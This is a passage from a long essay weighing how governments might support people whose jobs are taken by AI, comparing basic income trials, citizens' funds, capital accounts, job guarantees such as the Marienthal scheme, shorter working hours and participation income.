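The positions can be compared through a case where a government can afford only one of two measures for the dismissed translator. It can protect her payment in the constitution, so that parliament can no longer cut it. Or it can fund a post translating novels for public libraries. People would read her work, but a minister could close the post in any year.

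Someone who puts agency first would protect the payment, so that the person receiving it could look for a purpose in her own way and try again if she chose badly. If the government chose her purpose and got it wrong, she might be stuck with it. The weakness of this position is that she may never find a purpose. Ten years later she could be as secure and as aimless as the heir, and a defender of the position would have to say that the government had still given her the more important thing.

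Someone who puts meaning first would fund the translator's post, because she never missed the money. Scripter quotes the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who studied the rise in "deaths of despair" in the United States. They blame the loss of meaning, dignity and pride that comes with the loss of marriage and community, "not just or even primarily the loss of money". But their account covers much more than jobs, and workers who lost good jobs usually lost bargaining power as well. The harder problem is that the minister could close the post. The translator would then lose her readers a second time, with no more say in it than she had the first time.

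Others hold that neither value reduces to the other. They would probably want to split the money between a smaller protected payment and a part-time post that she could refuse. The examples of the housekeeper and the heir support this view, since each lacks something the other has and could not get it from more of what they already have. Self-determination theory supports it too, although people often cite the theory in favour of autonomy alone. According to the theory, people need autonomy, competence and relatedness together, and Martela and colleagues found that doing good to others mattered as well. This is the easiest of the four positions to defend as an account of a good life, but it is less helpful to a minister because it doesn't tell him how to divide the money. He could aim for a minimum of both, but he would still have to decide which to secure first. One reason to start with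 a protected income is that nobody can provide it for herself once her labour is worthless.

The last position is that income and social standing matter more than either meaning or control. The economist Brad DeLong writes that having "a valued social identity" matters more than being rich or having a job. Like Chan and colleagues, he points to unemployed people who feel better once they reach retirement age. On this view, the government should ask which choice would make the translator's neighbours respect her. The post might, but so might a payment that everyone receives without shame.

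This position explains the evidence on how people feel better than either of its rivals. It has more trouble explaining the heir, who has money and standing but still seems to be missing something. It also gives little reason to criticize the Gulf governments, whose citizens had comfortable incomes and respected jobs until their rulers began to withdraw some of the benefits. If people's incomes are replaced, as the question here assumes, standing alone would have to explain nearly all of the remaining loss. It may do so for a driver who loses his job while his neighbours keep theirs, but if they had lost theirs too, he might still want something to do or a say in who pays him.

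## Basic income and shared ownership: money as a source of control

A government that wanted to protect the dismissed translator's control without choosing a purpose for her would probably first consider giving her money. The best-known way to do this for everyone is a basic income, a regular cash payment with no means test or work requirement. Van Parijs, Widerquist and Pettit all favour one because people who can live without a job have less reason to obey an employer or plead with an official.

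### How a payment could help people refuse

openDemocracy's *The power to walk away* gives the usual argument. Workers without savings can turn down a particular job only if they have another one or can bear the consequences of having none. If they had an income to fall back on, they could threaten to quit and mean it, and employers who expected this would offer better conditions.

Suppose a cleaner with no savings earns $1,800 a month, and her manager starts demanding unpaid work on Saturdays. If she quits, her income falls to nothing. With a basic income of $1,000 a month, it would fall from $2,800 to $1,000. She loses $1,800 either way, but with the basic income she can still buy food while she looks for a better job.

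The size of the loss also matters, because people dread losing what they are used to. For this reason, *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* warns against replacing unemployment insurance with a basic income. In the OECD countries, a single worker on two-thirds of the average wage keeps about 65% of her net income soon after losing her job, and 78% in Denmark. No realistic basic income would replace as much of her income. But many insurance schemes refuse or delay payment to people who quit, so they protect workers better against dismissal than against a bad manager. A worker would be safest with both unemployment insurance and a basic income.

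On the meaning view, a basic income is useful but incomplete. It might let the cleaner leave a job she hates, but it would not bring the translator any readers. The translator would have time and money to look for a new purpose, but no other help in finding one.

### What it would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults and an annual output of about $31 trillion. Paying each adult $1,000 a month would cost

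270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion

a year, or a little over 10% of output. That is still less than the official poverty line for someone living alone, which is about $16,000 a year. A payment at the poverty line would cost $4.3 trillion, or 14% of output. American governments at all levels currently collect about a quarter of output in taxes.

These figures overstate the burden, because many people would pay for their own basic income. If a man receives $12,000 and his taxes rise by $12,000, he has lost nothing, though the higher tax rate might lead him to work less. The net transfer is from people whose taxes rise by more than the payment to people whose taxes rise by less.

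AI could make a basic income much easier to afford. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, a 30% tax on the extra output from AI would pay every adult $12,000. But paying every adult $60,000, a fairly ordinary salary, would cost $16.2 trillion, more than a third of that larger economy.

So the translator's full pay for life could not be a basic income. A government could afford to replace whole salaries only for some people, and officials would have to decide whose jobs AI had taken. That would give them the discretion that a basic income is supposed to remove.

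### Whether the payment would give workers power

The political theorists Alex Gourevitch and Lucas Stanczyk think campaigners for basic income should organise workers first. A payment large enough to free workers from their employers would be very expensive, and only a powerful workers' movement could overcome the resistance of the people who had to pay for it. In *Does Basic Income Assume a Can Opener?*, the sociologist David Calnitsky, who defends basic income, explains their objection with an old joke. An economist stranded on a desert island with a can of beans proposes to "assume" a can opener. In Gourevitch and Stanczyk's view, campaigners similarly assume a movement strong enough to win the payment.

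Calnitsky accepts that a generous payment needs strong support, but he thinks a smaller one could help build that support. Even a small payment makes it slightly easier to turn down a bad job. Since everyone receives it, much of the public has a reason to defend it and ask for more. It could also support people on strike. American employers objected to this in 1970, when the National Association of Manufacturers told Congress that nobody directly involved in a labour dispute should receive the guaranteed income that President Nixon had proposed.

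The best evidence for Calnitsky's view comes from Dauphin, a small Canadian town whose residents could all claim a guaranteed income for three years in the 1970s. He found that the share of people in the labour force fell by 11 percentage points, and that local businesses raised the wages they offered compared with businesses in similar towns. This is what should happen if the payment gives workers power. But the Canadian and Manitoban governments provided the money, so Dauphin's workers did not have to win it. The experiment therefore can't resolve Gourevitch and Stanczyk's doubts about how workers would get such a payment.

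Gourevitch has also argued that a basic income would not change employers' legal powers. Managers would still decide who does what and whom to dismiss. Workers who can leave may also quit individually instead of joining together to change the workplace.

Stuart White, another political theorist, distinguishes between reducing domination and ending it. If the cleaner can survive for a few months without a job, her manager still has power over her, but he has to use it more carefully. This distinction is a good answer to critics who call a small payment useless, or who say that employment is domination by its nature. It doesn't address the objection that even a large payment would leave people afraid to quit, because they would lose health insurance, pension rights and status. According to *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?*, White replies that governments could provide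 health insurance separately. They could protect pensions in the same way, but it is hard to see how they could replace status.

#### When employers no longer need workers

These arguments assume that an employer loses something when a worker leaves. If a machine could clean a building for less, a cleaner could not win better terms by threatening to quit, because her manager would already want to replace her. A basic income would still let a woman leave a violent husband or turn down degrading work, which is a good deal of freedom, but it would no longer give workers anything to bargain with.

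This weakens Calnitsky's case for starting small, because people could use a modest payment to win a larger one only while their labour was still needed. It also makes Gourevitch and Stanczyk's argument more urgent. If only organised workers can win a generous payment, they have to win it before AI takes away their leverage.

Critics of basic income often object that people would stop working and that the taxes funding the payment would shrink. This objection would be much weaker if machines did most of the work, because governments could tax the machines' owners and it would matter much less how many people chose not to work. The difficult question would be who controlled the payment.

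### What the trials found

Trials in several countries have tested how people behave when they receive a basic income. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied a programme in Texas and Illinois run by two charities. A lottery gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month, and another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. Participants' average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40%. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German trial that compared 107 recipients with 1,580 people who received no monthly payment.

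| | American trial | German trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | 107 adults aged 21 to 40 living alone |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years |
| Employment | Down 4.1 percentage points | No change |
| Hours worked | Down 1 to 2 a week | Down about 1.3 a week |
| Use of time | More leisure | 1.3 more hours a week with friends |
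| Sense of control | More budgeting and planning | Felt more autonomous |
| Purpose and well-being | Well-being higher in the first year only | More purpose and life satisfaction throughout |

#### The American trial

The American recipients worked a little less, and so did their partners. Recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure, with no clear increase in childcare or exercise. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about pay, benefits, stability and daily conditions at work, and found no improvement. Their estimates rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. If the money had given recipients more power over employers, they should have found better jobs.

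There is better evidence that the recipients felt able to plan. *Key Findings* (2024), by OpenResearch, which led the study, reports that they were 5% more likely than the comparison group to have a budget, 8% more likely to plan for large expenses and 6 percentage points more likely to intend to continue their education. One recipient, Kendra, said she felt "more in control of my destiny". The average recipient had more ideas for a business but was no more likely to have started one. OpenResearch defines agency as the ability and resources to think about, plan and pursue goals. This definition is close to setting aims and acting on them, but it leaves out whether anyone else has power over the person's income.

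The payment did not weaken the norm to work. OpenResearch reports that after three years of unconditional payments, recipients valued work about 2% more on a scale of attitudes and were more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans. In interviews, some recipients who had found jobs credited their own effort and imagined that other people would waste the money. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a basic income will make joblessness respectable, although a payment to everyone might change attitudes even if a payment to a few people does not.

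The money also did not give recipients more of a political voice. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found no effect on political participation. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the paper ruled out an effect as large as the usual gap in participation between income groups. Many recipients told OpenResearch that they avoided politics because it was stressful or divisive. However, the money came from charities, so they had no reason to organise to defend it, as people who depended on a public payment might.

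#### The German trial

The German results are much more encouraging. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found that recipients felt more autonomous in their own lives than the comparison group, by 0.32 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 63% of it. Recipients' sense of purpose rose by 0.25 standard deviations, which would move the same person above about 60%.

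Both findings have weaknesses. The researchers first asked about autonomy after the payments had begun, so they cannot check whether the 107 recipients felt freer than the others beforehand. The gain in purpose is only weakly significant without an adjustment for a small difference between the groups at the start, and about half of the gain came from a decline in the comparison group. A charity that supports basic income paid for the trial, which might have tempted recipients to give favourable answers. But they were no more likely than other people to say they supported the policy, and their reports about work matched official records.

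An update from March 2026 adds a survey taken 18 months after the last payment, when most of the improvement in well-being remained. Bohmann and colleagues think recipients had made lasting changes to their lives, such as sleeping better and seeing more of their friends. Recipients had also saved about €455 a month more than they otherwise would have, or some €16,000 over three years, and many may still have been enjoying the security of that money.

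Recipients were no more likely to change jobs, which surprised the researchers, but they became more satisfied with their work in the second half of the trial. Susann Fiedler, one of the researchers, told WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) that even having the option to leave "changes how people experience their work". The agency view predicts this effect. A person can benefit from the power to refuse without refusing anything, if her manager treats her better or she stops feeling trapped.

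To explain why the Germans gained so much more than the Americans, Bohmann and colleagues point out that the German recipients lived alone and decided for themselves how to spend the money, whereas the American payments went to households of three people on average. Germany also has near-universal health insurance and stronger protection for workers, so recipients could spend more of the money on the lives they wanted. This explanation is plausible, and it would support the agency view, because control over the money would then matter more than the amount. But the researchers offered it after seeing both sets of results, and the trials differ in other ways. At the start, 94% of the Germans had paid work, compared with 58% of the Americans.

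#### The Finnish trial

Finland's trial came closer to testing what happens when officials lose their power over claimants. In 2017 and 2018, the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as the basic unemployment benefit. They didn't have to look for work to receive it, and they kept it if they found a job. Bernhard and colleagues cite a study by Verho and colleagues that found no effect on employment.

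In a telephone survey near the end of the scheme, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for other unemployed people. They also felt more confident about their future and their ability to influence society. This suggests that removing conditions can help even if incomes hardly change. However, only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, and those who did may have been unusually happy with the scheme.

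#### Smaller American trials

Some campaigners cite trials in which a guaranteed income increased employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed 122 American programmes that paid about $481 million to more than 40,000 people between 2017 and 2025. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the 30 programmes that chose recipients at random and published employment results. But it fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four trials with at least 500 recipients.

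The larger trials deserve more weight, because half of the thirty trials had 151 recipients or fewer, too few to detect a modest change reliably. On average, 37% of participants dropped out. If people who were doing badly were less likely to answer the final survey, a trial could seem to have helped when it had not.

#### What short trials leave open

A payment with an end date gives people a good reason to keep their jobs. A 30-year-old engineer who quits for three years may struggle to return to her career, but she would never need to return if the payment lasted for life. The American recipients looked harder for work in the final year, presumably because the money was about to stop. A permanent payment might therefore lead more people to leave work, and Bohmann and colleagues accept that a longer trial could have had this effect.

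Trials with few recipients also leave the rest of society unchanged. Bernhard and colleagues paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, which gave employers no reason to raise wages and neighbours no reason to change their opinion of people without jobs. Nobody paid higher taxes to fund the payments. The Dauphin experiment comes closer to showing these wider effects, although it covered one small town and its payments also ended.

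For the agency view, the most serious gap in the trials is that recipients could expect the donors to keep their promise. They knew how much money would arrive and when it would stop, and no politician campaigned to cut it halfway through. The trials can show how a short period of financial security affects people, but not how they would feel after twenty years of depending on a government that did not need them.

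#### The Chan review's verdict

Chan and colleagues concluded that money alone is "highly insufficient" without considering these trials. The German recipients found their lives more meaningful even though nobody gave them a role or a timetable, which counts against any claim that money can't increase people's sense of purpose. The American results fit the conclusion better, since recipients gained leisure but were no happier by the third year.

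Neither trial studied people who had permanently lost their work. Most of the Germans received a basic income on top of a wage, and Bohmann and colleagues suspect that staying in work helped them by preserving the routine, company and purpose on Jahoda's list. A basic income could do much less for someone without a job. The trials confirm that money is valuable, but it remains uncertain whether money would be "highly" insufficient for people without jobs. The evidence on retired people gives some reason for optimism if the income is secure.

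### Three ways to secure the money

If people are going to depend on a payment for decades, then on the agency view it matters who could take it away. The main choices are a sum that parliament sets each year, a right written into the constitution, and property that people own.

#### A yearly vote or a constitutional right

Some republicans, including Frank Lovett, would like to put a basic income in the constitution so that a new majority could not easily remove it. If a constitutional right reduced the yearly chance of a cut to the translator's payment from 2% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one cut over forty years would fall from about 55% to about 8%. The 0.2% is only a guess, but the example shows how much a small yearly risk matters to someone who has no other way to earn.

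The value of a constitutional guarantee would depend heavily on its wording. If the constitution promised a fixed sum and prices rose by 3% a year, the payment would lose half its value in about 23 years without anyone voting to cut it. Linking the payment to prices would prevent this, but recipients would still fall behind everyone else if output grew quickly. Linking it to national output would raise payments as the economy grew, but reduce them in a recession.

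A constitutional right also takes power away from later voters. Someone who cares mainly about the translator's independence will welcome this, but someone who cares more about collective self-government may prefer the yearly vote, provided that people without jobs have as much influence over it as anyone else. They might not if nobody needed their labour.

#### Citizens' funds

A citizens' fund is a pool of investments that the public owns. At a return of 4%, Norway's oil fund would earn at least $12,000 a year for each citizen, as much as the basic income in the American example. But Norwegians can't withdraw their share. The government spends part of the return through its ordinary budget, so a citizen who wants more of it can get it only through politics.

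Alaska's fund sends residents a yearly dividend, but it isn't fully secure either. The state constitution protects the invested capital, while politicians decide how much to pay out. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, reducing it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 a person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, so public ownership of the fund did not give residents a legal right to the dividend. But it had given them something to defend, and in 2018 angry Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount.

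#### Capital accounts

With a capital account, each person owns the investments. She can sell them to start a business, and taking them from her would mean seizing property. But the accounts would be hard to fund. An income of $16,000 a year at a 4% return requires $400,000 of capital per person, or $108 trillion for 270 million adults, which is about three and a half years of US output.

Existing schemes are tiny by comparison. A US law passed in 2025 gives $1,000 in an investment account to each American child born between 2025 and 2028, and let families start adding money in July 2026. If the $1,000 grew by 4% a year after inflation, with nothing added or withdrawn, it would be worth about $12,800 when the child turned 65, enough to produce roughly $500 a year. Rich parents can add thousands of dollars and poor ones usually can't, so the accounts may widen the gap in security between rich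 and poor families.

Private owners can also lose what they have through bad luck or bad decisions. A man who sells his account at 25 to fund a restaurant that fails could have nothing at 50. A rule that people could spend the income but never the capital would protect him, but it would take away some of the freedom that made ownership attractive.

#### Shares in AI companies

Governments could also build up a fund by taking shares in the companies that profit from automation. In 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had already helped to fund the American trial, proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year to a national fund that would pay every adult. Unlike wages, shares in AI companies should pay more if AI replaces more workers. But they would be risky, because today's leading companies may not be the ones that profit most. A fund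 that owned part of every large company would be safer, and would still gain if automation raised profits in general.

This kind of ownership could give the public some control over AI as well as an income from it, because shareholders vote on who runs a company. If the shares were held in millions of private accounts, most owners would probably leave the voting to whoever managed their investments. A public fund could vote as a single large owner, but the government might use it for its own purposes, and citizens would have little say unless they could influence how the fund voted.

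#### A temporary basic income

The German researchers have discussed a cheaper idea, which WU Vienna reported in May 2026. People could draw a basic income for limited periods during their lives, for example to retrain, care for a relative or recover from a crisis. This fits the researchers' finding that the benefits outlasted the payments. It would help a nurse who needed two years to qualify as a teacher, but it would do much less for the translator if no employer wanted her afterwards.

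#### How the two views rank them

On the agency view, property protects a person's independence best, followed by a constitutional right to an income, and then an income that depends on a yearly vote. Property would also have an advantage if ordinary people lost their political leverage. Rich investors need courts that protect shareholders, so people who owned the same kind of shares would benefit from rules that powerful people want to keep. A benefit that only the poor relied on would lack that support. But a government could still treat small accounts differently from large ones, and no form of ownership is safe from a state that ignores its courts.

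Someone who cares more about collective control might rank a public fund that citizens direct through elections above private accounts, even though the fund leaves each person's income less secure. Widerquist would probably dislike this tradeoff, since he doesn't want anyone to live at the mercy of a majority.

On the meaning view, the source of people's income hardly matters. A translator who lost her work to AI would have the same money and just as little to do whether parliament set the payment, the constitution guaranteed it or it came from a portfolio of shares. A defender of this view might prefer a dividend to a benefit if it spared the translator some embarrassment, since Alaskans don't have to justify receiving theirs, but she would still have no one to read her translations.

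## Guaranteed jobs, shorter hours and civic roles: replacing what work gave

If the translator's main loss is her readers, then to help her, a government would have to offer her something to do that other people value. It could guarantee her a job, divide the remaining work so that she kept some, or give unpaid roles more of the standing that jobs have now. On the agency view, it matters what would happen to her if she turned the offer down.

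### The job guarantee in Marienthal

A job guarantee is a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one. Austria tested one in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda studied unemployed factory workers in the 1930s. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates the scheme, which ran from October 2020 to March 2024.

The regional employment service promised about eight weeks of training and then a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Of the 80 people who found work during the scheme, 45 joined a new social enterprise, in jobs such as carpentry, tailoring and gardening. The rest went to ordinary employers, mostly with a wage subsidy. Pay started at about €1,500 a month, the minimum in collective agreements. Staff tried to match the jobs to people's skills and interests. Werner V., a 60-year-old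 with several degrees, had sent more than 600 job applications in three years. Through the scheme, he worked with the local museum to document the history of the Marienthal site.

To measure the effects, Kasy and Lehner paired similar people among the first 62 participants and randomly chose one from each pair to start four months earlier. They asked both groups about money and Jahoda's five latent benefits in February 2021, when only the early starters had begun their jobs.

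| Score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) | Early starters | Still waiting for jobs | Chance of a gain this large if the scheme had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Regular activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |

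The early starters also reported greater well-being, though not clearly less anxiety or depression. Recognition from other people improved. Kasy and Lehner also list collective purpose among the scheme's benefits, but that gain was small enough to be due to chance. Only 43 people answered these questions, so the researchers could easily have missed a real gain in purpose.

A year later, Kasy and Lehner compared everyone in the scheme with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. Participants still had a higher combined score on the six measures (0.65 against 0.52), but only 30% of the unemployed people in the other towns answered the survey.

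The promise of a job may have helped people before they did any work. In February 2021, participants who had just begun training and were still waiting for a job rated their social status at 0.61, compared with 0.50 in the other towns. Similarly, Fryer and McKenna's temporarily laid-off engineers coped well because they knew when they would go back. This fits the agency view better than the idea that people need the activity itself.

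The trial can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the money. Average income was €1,280 a month among early starters and €888 among those still waiting, and nobody received the extra €390 or so without working. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the extra income explains such large effects, but it was a 44% increase for people who were struggling to pay their bills. They also did not measure people's sense of control over their lives.

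The scheme almost eliminated long-term unemployment in the town, with no sign that participants were taking jobs from other residents. Public spending on each participant averaged €1,092 a month, compared with €850 in the other towns.

### Paid work and cash in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) compared having a job with receiving the same amount of money without one. The study recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and had no legal right to work. For eight weeks, one group received 450 taka a week, about $5.30, for answering a five-minute survey. A second group earned the same amount by recording what their neighbours were doing for about seven and a half hours a week. A third group received 50 taka a week for the survey.

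The job raised an index of mental and social well-being by 0.21 compared with the third group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. Severity of depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, nearly as much as the initial difference between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence and those who had not.

After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers another week of the same job. More than half preferred working unpaid to being paid 200 taka for a short survey.

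The workers also felt more in control of events in their lives than the people who received only cash. This complicates the idea that money gives people control and jobs give them purpose. Despite this feeling, the workers still couldn't legally take a job outside the camp, and the work was due to end after eight weeks.

Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that helping the community or meeting neighbours explained the job's benefits. The clearest change was in how valuable people thought they were to their families. Men ranked themselves higher within the family when they had the job, but lower when they received only cash. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The men may have needed to be breadwinners more than they needed the work itself, so the job might do less for men in a society that did not expect them to earn.

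These refugees had very little to do, and men spent about two and a half hours a day completely idle. A translator with a full salary for life would have many more ways to fill her time. Two months of small payments also can't show what a secure income would do. In the German trial, people's sense of purpose rose with cash alone.

The Civilian Conservation Corps employed young American men on environmental projects during the Great Depression. Chan and colleagues cite research suggesting that it added about a year to participants' lives and 4.6% to their lifetime earnings. But these men later found employers who wanted them, and AI might make that much harder.

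### Whether jobs made to keep people busy can be meaningful

The refugees' job was similar to translating texts that nobody reads. Hussam and colleagues devised it for their experiment, but the workers, who were told that charities needed better information about life in the camp, still benefited from it. The paper also cites a study in which 94% of people in jobs that sociologists had called useless or alienating considered their work meaningful.

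This answers the objection to made-up jobs on a subjective theory of meaning but not on an objective one, because people can be mistaken about whether their work does any good. A job guarantee may also make it hard for them to keep believing that their work does good. If a ministry creates a post because the translator has nothing to do, she will probably suspect that it exists for her benefit and not for her readers'.

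The best reply is that a lot of useful work goes undone because the people who need it can't pay for it. In Gramatneusiedl, two participants looked after the animals, house and garden at a centre that provides animal therapy for children with autism and other conditions. Their help let the centre care for more children. Governments could also pay people to tutor pupils who have fallen behind or to visit old people who live alone.

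This reply is convincing for a few dozen people, but less convincing for thousands. Gramatneusiedl has a labour force of about 4,000. If AI took half their jobs, the town would have to find useful work for 2,000 people. A third of the jobs in its social enterprise were in carpentry, and at that rate the town would gain more than 600 carpenters. Care and teaching could absorb more people, because children and patients often want someone's time and attention. But some of the displaced workers would be bad at this work or dislike it, and a lonely old man gains little from a visitor who doesn't want to be there.

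### An offer and a condition

In Gramatneusiedl, participants had to attend the training to keep their benefits, but they could refuse the job. Austrian law normally lets officials stop the benefits of people who turn down a suitable job.

This difference matters a great deal on the agency view. If a man can choose between a monthly benefit of €888 and a guaranteed job that would give him €1,280, refusing the job costs him €392 a month. If his benefit depends on taking the job, refusing it costs him €1,280, his whole income. The work and the pay are the same in both cases, but in the second he has to put up with almost anything his supervisor demands.

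Nobody turned down a job the scheme offered after the training. Higher pay may explain this, but the result still suggests that compulsion would have added little. Compulsion would mostly have affected people with a reason to refuse, such as a daughter caring for her dying mother.

A voluntary guarantee could even strengthen people's power to refuse. In slides for a talk about the trial, Kasy and Lehner (2023) mention a better bargaining position for the worst off, with both employers and officials. A cleaner whose manager demands unpaid Saturday work could leave for the guaranteed job, so private employers would have to treat their workers at least as well as the scheme did.

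If AI removed most other jobs, a job guarantee scheme might become the only employer in town. A worker with a bad supervisor would have no other job to move to, so to leave she would need an income that didn't depend on working for the scheme. The guarantee would also depend on continued funding, and the one in Gramatneusiedl ended after three and a half years.

Making people work for their own good is paternalistic, but offering them a job they can turn down is not. Some people defend work requirements on other grounds, arguing that those who live on others' labour should contribute something in return. That is a serious argument as long as other people have to do the work. If machines produced nearly everything, someone who refused a job would not be leaving their share of the work to anyone else.

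### How much paid work people need

If people need only a little paid work, a country could spread the remaining hours among everyone. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, and AI takes over four-fifths of their work. The remaining 800 hours could provide full-time jobs for 20 people and leave 80 without work, or provide eight hours a week for all 100.

In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of paid work that benefits mental health. They used British survey data from 2009 to 2018 on about 85,000 people and followed the same people as their hours changed. On a mental health scale from 0 to 36, unemployed men who moved into jobs of eight hours a week or less gained 1.1 points, and women gained 0.9. Those who moved into jobs of 36 to 40 hours gained 1.8 and 1.2 points. The researchers adjusted for household income, so extra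 money does not explain these gains. They concluded that about one day of paid work a week is enough to benefit mental health and that no particular number of hours is best.

Some results don't fit this conclusion well. Men who had been neither working nor looking for a job showed no clear improvement in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours a week. Employed men working 8 to 16 hours had worse mental health than those working full time. Life satisfaction rose by half a point out of seven for unemployed men who started very small jobs, but hardly changed for women. Kamerāde and colleagues suspect that some of the irregularities come from British benefit rules, under which people could lose support if they worked more than 16 hours.

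Small jobs may also suit the people who take them. A mother who wants only eight hours of work a week may be happy with it, while an engineer whose employer cuts him from 40 hours to eight may not be. Job quality matters too. Senhu Wang, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that jobs in which employers treat people with disrespect or give them no security do not bring the same benefits.

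On the agency view, a good reason to share hours is to keep more people necessary. If 20 people did all the work that 100 could share, the other 80 would have no labor to withhold in a strike. But sharing is difficult when the remaining work takes years to learn. Five surgeons who each operate one day a week need five times as much training in total as one who operates five days a week, and they would probably be worse at it. People who shared hours would also earn much less, unless their hourly pay rose sharply or they had another income.

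A legal limit on working hours can look paternalistic because it stops people who want to work longer. John Stuart Mill, who usually opposed paternalism, answered this objection with an example. Suppose every factory worker would prefer a nine-hour day to a ten-hour one at nearly the same pay. A worwho goes home early while the others stay earns less, so nobody does, but a law would let them all have the shorter day. This argument justifies a limit that most workers support, but not one that officials impose because they think leisure is good for people.

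#### Gourevitch's case for sharing the work

Alex Gourevitch, who doubts that a basic income would free workers, also thinks its supporters forget that someone has to produce what people buy with it. The money is worth something only if there is food, housing and medical care to buy, so some people could live on it without working only if enough others worked. If nobody had to work or felt that they should, a country could fill unpleasant but necessary jobs only by paying very high wages. Some people would then live in idleness because others happened to want the money.

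Gourevitch would prefer everyone to take on a fair share of the necessary labour, under democratic control of the economy. Nobody would have to do hard or dull work all their life, and he thinks an eight-hour day might shrink to four. People would then contribute to one another's freedom through their work.

His proposal fits both views, because people would have useful work and a say in how the country organised it. He adds that free time is worth much less without the means to use it. A basic income would cover a retired chemist's groceries but not a laboratory. Somebody has to build and run laboratories, so a society that wanted everyone to develop their talents would need more labour than one that only fed and housed them.

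The argument is weakest for people who don't accept the duty. Gourevitch says that if everyone were willing to do their share, nobody would be forced, because others would step in if one person stopped. That holds if only a few people refuse. But in a society that expects everyone to work, a man who would rather paint all day could face a good deal of disapproval, and Widerquist would want him to be able to refuse.

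Gourevitch's argument also depends on how much human labour remains necessary. He doubts that machines could ever replace all of it, because childcare, teaching and health care need people, and machines need supervision and repair. If he is wrong about most of these, there will be little necessary work left for people to share.

### Participation income and paid care

In 1996 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income, a compromise between a basic income and a job guarantee. It would go to everyone who contributed to society, for example by having a job, looking for one, studying, caring for a relative or volunteering. People too ill to do any of these would also receive it. The translator could qualify by teaching Hungarian to her neighbours, and the government would publicly recognise her teaching as a contribution by paying her.

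On the meaning view, a participation income has an advantage over a basic income because it could give unpaid roles some of the respect that jobs have. In the studies of older volunteers, an hour or two a week seemed to bring most of the benefits, so the participation requirement could be light.

On the agency view, the problem is that someone has to decide which activities count. An official might accept a football coach but reject a woman who spends her days writing a novel. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton, who study how governments administer welfare, have objected that checking such activities properly would be costly and intrusive. If officials stopped checking, the condition would mean very little. If they did check, a daughter who cares for her father might have to prove how many hours she spends with him, and could lose her income if an inspector didn't believe her.

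Paying for care directly would be simpler. A woman who gives up her job to look after her disabled son often depends on her husband's wage, and a payment of her own would make it easier for her to leave her husband. But if the payment were her only income and stopped when she handed the care to someone else, she would lose the power to refuse the role. A basic income with an extra payment for carers would avoid this, because she would keep most of her income if she stopped providing care.

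A participation income is less paternalistic than a job guarantee with conditions, since it accepts many kinds of activity. But it still rests on the judgement that volunteering deserves support and playing computer games doesn't. Few taxpayers would dispute that, though they might disagree about whether a novelist should qualify.

### Policies that shape leisure

Daniel Susskind thinks governments should prepare for a world with less work with leisure policies as well as labour market policies. In *A World Without Work* (2020), he argues that a basic income would share out money but would not give people a way to show one another that they were contributing. He therefore prefers a conditional basic income, under which people without jobs would do something useful for their community in return.

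He also wants governments to help people use their free time well. Governments already do this more than most people notice, by funding museums, sports centres, public broadcasting and school music lessons. If people had forty more free hours a week, these funding choices would matter much more.

A leisure policy can give people more choices without pushing them towards any one. A town that opens a workshop, a theatre and a boxing club gives the displaced lorry driver three options he couldn't easily have provided for himself. The neutrality argument is a weak objection to such a policy as long as he can stay at home without losing his income. It is a much stronger objection to Susskind's condition, which would make his income depend on whether others approved of how he spent his time.

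The French philosopher André Gorz went further and wanted people to move between paid work, care, community projects and art throughout their lives, so that a job would no longer define who they were. If he is right, the translator's loss comes partly from having had to put twenty years of her life into one occupation. Gorz's ideas influenced the post-growth movement, which wants rich countries to stop making economic growth their main goal, partly because growth damages the environment.

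A government probably can't give people a new identity, but it can change the rules that support one based on work. Reaching retirement age makes it respectable not to have a job, and a right to take a paid year off every ten years could do the same for younger people. A government that stops requiring job applications from people no employer wants isn't telling them how to live. A campaign to persuade people that their careers never mattered would be paternalistic, and insulting to those who had loved theirs.

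### Steering AI towards helping workers

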